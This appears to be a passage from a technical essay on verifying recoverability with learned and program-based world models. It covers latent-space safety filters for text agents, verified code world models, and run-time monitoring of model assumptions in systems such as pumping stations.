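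The condition about the distribution is the one most likely to fail, because recoveries start from faults, which are rare in operating data, and a new backup controller will visit states that the old one avoided. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot trained mainly in one corridor. The robot finds a rarely used shortcut that the model predicts is safe, but forklifts missing from the training data also use it. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified and that error estimates be updated as the robot gathers data. Delgrange notes that current estimates are conservative and often assume a fixed distribution or a fully explored environment.

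### Recovery computed in latent space

Learned models can already help systems avoid failure, even without an interface that supports a proof. A safety filter checks a controller's proposed actions and replaces those that would make failure unavoidable. Researchers have built these filters to use camera images as well as physical states. In the 2026 conference paper *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues built one for AI agents that observe their environment through text.

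Their filter is a small language model whose latent state encodes the text. For each latent state z and action a, it estimates Q(z, a), the smallest margin from failure the system would ever have if it took that action and then acted as safely as possible. If Q is negative, the filter replaces the proposed action with the one that has the highest Q. This is the learned counterpart of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, trained in a simulator instead of calculated on a grid.

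In one test, the agent steers a car past obstacles using written descriptions of their positions. The table compares the filter's recovery policy with the alternatives when each drives the car by itself.

| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same method with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Latent-space filter | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
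| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general-purpose models had no training for this task, and stronger ones have appeared since. More important for recoverability, the filter flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that it overestimates the policy's ability to recover. An engineer who used its estimates in a proof would therefore count some points of no return as recoverable.

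A shopping test shows how such an agent can pass a point of no return. A cart holds seven items worth $469.89, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove at most five items. One unprotected model first removed the items priced at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. With two removals left, the cheapest pair it could keep cost $34.00 and $16.99, which is 99 cents over budget. The third removal had made success impossible, but the model still made two more. The filter and GPT-4o each kept the cart within budget in seven of eight trials, while the unprotected model did so in five.

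The actions with Q ≥ 0 form an estimate of the admissible inputs that modules sharing an actuator would have to publish. But Q averages over random outcomes, so a nonnegative value doesn't mean the agent can stay safe under every disturbance. Training also requires a simulator that reports failures reliably, which Pandya and colleagues say many settings lack.

### World models written as programs

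An AI system can also write the world model as a program with named variables. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), a person declares the variables, the possible actions, the rules in plain language and the invariants (conditions that must always hold). A language model then writes the program that computes the next state. The software accepts the program if it has the right form and satisfies the invariants on a set of test cases. A second model can also criticise the program.

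The tests used three small worlds: a software team's backlog, a shared pool of resources and a hospital triage queue. The accepted programs predicted all 24 test runs of 20 steps exactly. A language model that predicted each next state directly got none of the 24 completely right. A neural network trained on 10,000 transitions failed every test far outside its training range, while the programs passed them all. A program with correct rules has no one-step error to accumulate, whereas a predictor with an independent 1% chance of error per step would get 82% of 20-step runs exactly right.

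Named variables make most interface information easy to write down. A program for station A can have variables for its fuel, reservations and pump state. If the program has finitely many states, a tool can compute which continuations become unavailable after each trace. Schwoebel and colleagues don't check for lost continuations. Their invariants are safety properties, so a world that gets stuck forever can satisfy all of them. Random events enter through a seed, the number that starts a random sequence. A recoverability check would have to treat the seed as a disturbance, since otherwise it could count a lucky outcome as something the controller can choose.

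Larger worlds need several programs, and the way they are combined affects what each program's interface can guarantee. One option is a product of experts, in which each small program assigns probabilities to the next state, and the model multiplies these and rescales the results to total 1. Suppose one program gives a pump restart a probability of 0.9 and another, which models the generator, gives it 0.2. The products are 0.18 for a restart and 0.08 for no restart, so the combined probability of a restart is 0.18/0.26, or 0.69, and the first program's guarantee of 0.9 no longer holds. If any program gives an outcome zero probability, the whole model does too, even if that outcome is a way to recover or a disturbance that the proof should cover.

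Delgrange proposes, without experiments, a loop in which a language model writes a program in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models, and a model checker tests it against a specification. The language model then uses any counterexamples to revise the program. If a corridor is blocked, for instance, a robot would get a revised model and a new route.

ARIA plans to do something similar on a larger scale. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann describes a database in which many AI agents store models, specifications and proofs. The database could require a proof before accepting a change, and agents could add a fact without rechecking everything. It would store certificates with the models they certify, and when a certificate failed, counterexamples would guide the next search. People would concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions, since the checker would check the proofs.

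### What checking a program establishes

A successful check proves that the program has the stated interface properties, but not that the program matches the world. Suppose that in a program, each restart burns 6 litres of fuel and two stations share a 12-litre store. A checker can correctly prove that both stations can restart once. If the real pumps have aged and burn 7 litres per restart, only one station can restart, and examining the program won't reveal this.

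Schwoebel and colleagues saw a related failure when they used a weaker language model with 3 billion parameters. Every program it wrote passed the checks, but none reproduced all the rules correctly. Testing more cases, or proving the invariants for all states, would not detect wrong rules that also satisfy the invariants. Stronger models will probably write better programs, but they too can only encode what the declared rules and the available data contain.

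### Can a model of an open environment be faithful?

The sceptical view is that faithful models of open environments are out of reach. Such environments contain people, weather, wear and other machines, and no list of disturbances is certain to be complete. Delgrange observes that many methods for verified learning assume an accurate model or known dynamics, and that these assumptions fail in open-ended settings, where guarantees matter most. More data may not be enough. Schwoebel and colleagues cite research finding that video-generation models miss the underlying physical laws even at large scale.

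Recovery makes the problem worse, because a planner searches the model for a way to recover. Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 strategies, none of which works, and model errors give each a 1% chance of looking successful. About ten will look successful, or more if the planner considers more strategies, and it will choose one of them.

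One reply is to restrict the domain. Schwoebel and colleagues limit their method to worlds whose rules people can write down and leave worlds seen through cameras to learned models. ARIA's candidate applications include energy dispatch, industrial process control and medical devices, where engineers already have equations and measurements. For scientific models of climate or epidemics, where the causal structure is uncertain, Ammann suggests it may be necessary to verify consistency instead of correctness.

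Another reply is to state where each model is valid. Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator may come with explicit validity assumptions, whereas a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises. A recovery proof then has to cover the whole path back and treat leaving the valid region as a failure, as it does when gains hold only in a limited region.

These replies are convincing for a pumping station with known pipes and sensors at its boundary. They are less convincing for a robot in a busy street, because the situations that call for recovery may fall outside the region where anyone could justify the model. The sceptics are therefore right about open environments as a whole, but their argument does not rule out useful proofs for bounded systems.

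### Monitoring assumptions at run time

A monitor can check the remaining assumptions while the system runs. Ammann, like Dalrymple and colleagues, plans one that compares observations with the model. In a modular system, each interface assumption could have its own monitor, so the operator could see which part of the proof no longer holds.

The monitor has to raise the alarm early enough for the backup to start before the proof's assumptions fail. Suppose station B's recovery proof assumes that the incoming pressure stays within 2 bar of its target. If the pressure can change by 0.3 bar per minute, and detecting the problem and starting the backup takes 3 minutes, the alarm must sound when the pressure is 1.1 bar from its target. The interface therefore needs a limit on how fast each assumed quantity can change, as well as a limit on its size.

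Some assumptions are harder to monitor. If a pump fails on 2% of starts but its interface lists a 1% failure rate, 100 starts will produce two failures on average instead of one, which is too small a difference to show that anything is wrong. Assumptions about a latent variable are even harder to monitor because no sensor measures it directly.

Observing normal operation also can't confirm that an unused recovery option still works. A diesel pump that has stood idle for a year may no longer start, but no observation would contradict a model that says it does. Engineers have to run the pump from time to time, and the interface should state how recent the last successful test must be. A proof that relies on an untested option can wrongly conclude that the system is recoverable, just as it can when over-approximation adds a recovery route that doesn't exist.

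### Which information is available

The table rates each kind of interface information. "Available" means a known method can establish it for the model, and "estimable" means engineers can only measure or sample it. Only the last row concerns whether the model matches the world.

| Interface information | Neural modules | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Which modules affect which | Available if the architecture fixes the connections, otherwise estimable | Available |
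| Continuations that may become unavailable | No known method for large latent states | Available for finite programs |
| Whether the controller or a disturbance decides | No known method from data alone | Available if the author declares it |
| Return-time bounds | Available for small networks with physical variables, otherwise estimable | Available for finite programs |
| Demand for shared resources | Estimable if sensors measure the resource | Available for declared resources |
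| Gains | Available for small networks with physical variables | Available for many explicit equations |
| Admissible shared inputs | Estimable | Available for small state spaces |
| Probability of recovery | Estimable | Available, given the probabilities in the program |
| Error relative to the real system | Estimable where test data exist | Estimable where test data exist |

The third row is difficult for neural models because data record only what happened, not what anyone could have ensured. Footage of the jamming valve, for instance, can't show whether stroke speed or grit caused the jam. Experiments that deliberately vary the speed can help, but the engineer first has to suspect that speed matters.

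A designer can use different kinds of model for different parts of a system. A program is well suited to a pumping station's reservation rules, and a small network with physical variables is well suited to the pressure in the main. The two can share an interface if both describe the connection in measured quantities such as pressure and flow. A camera-based module could then supply extra warnings without the recovery proof depending on its latent state.
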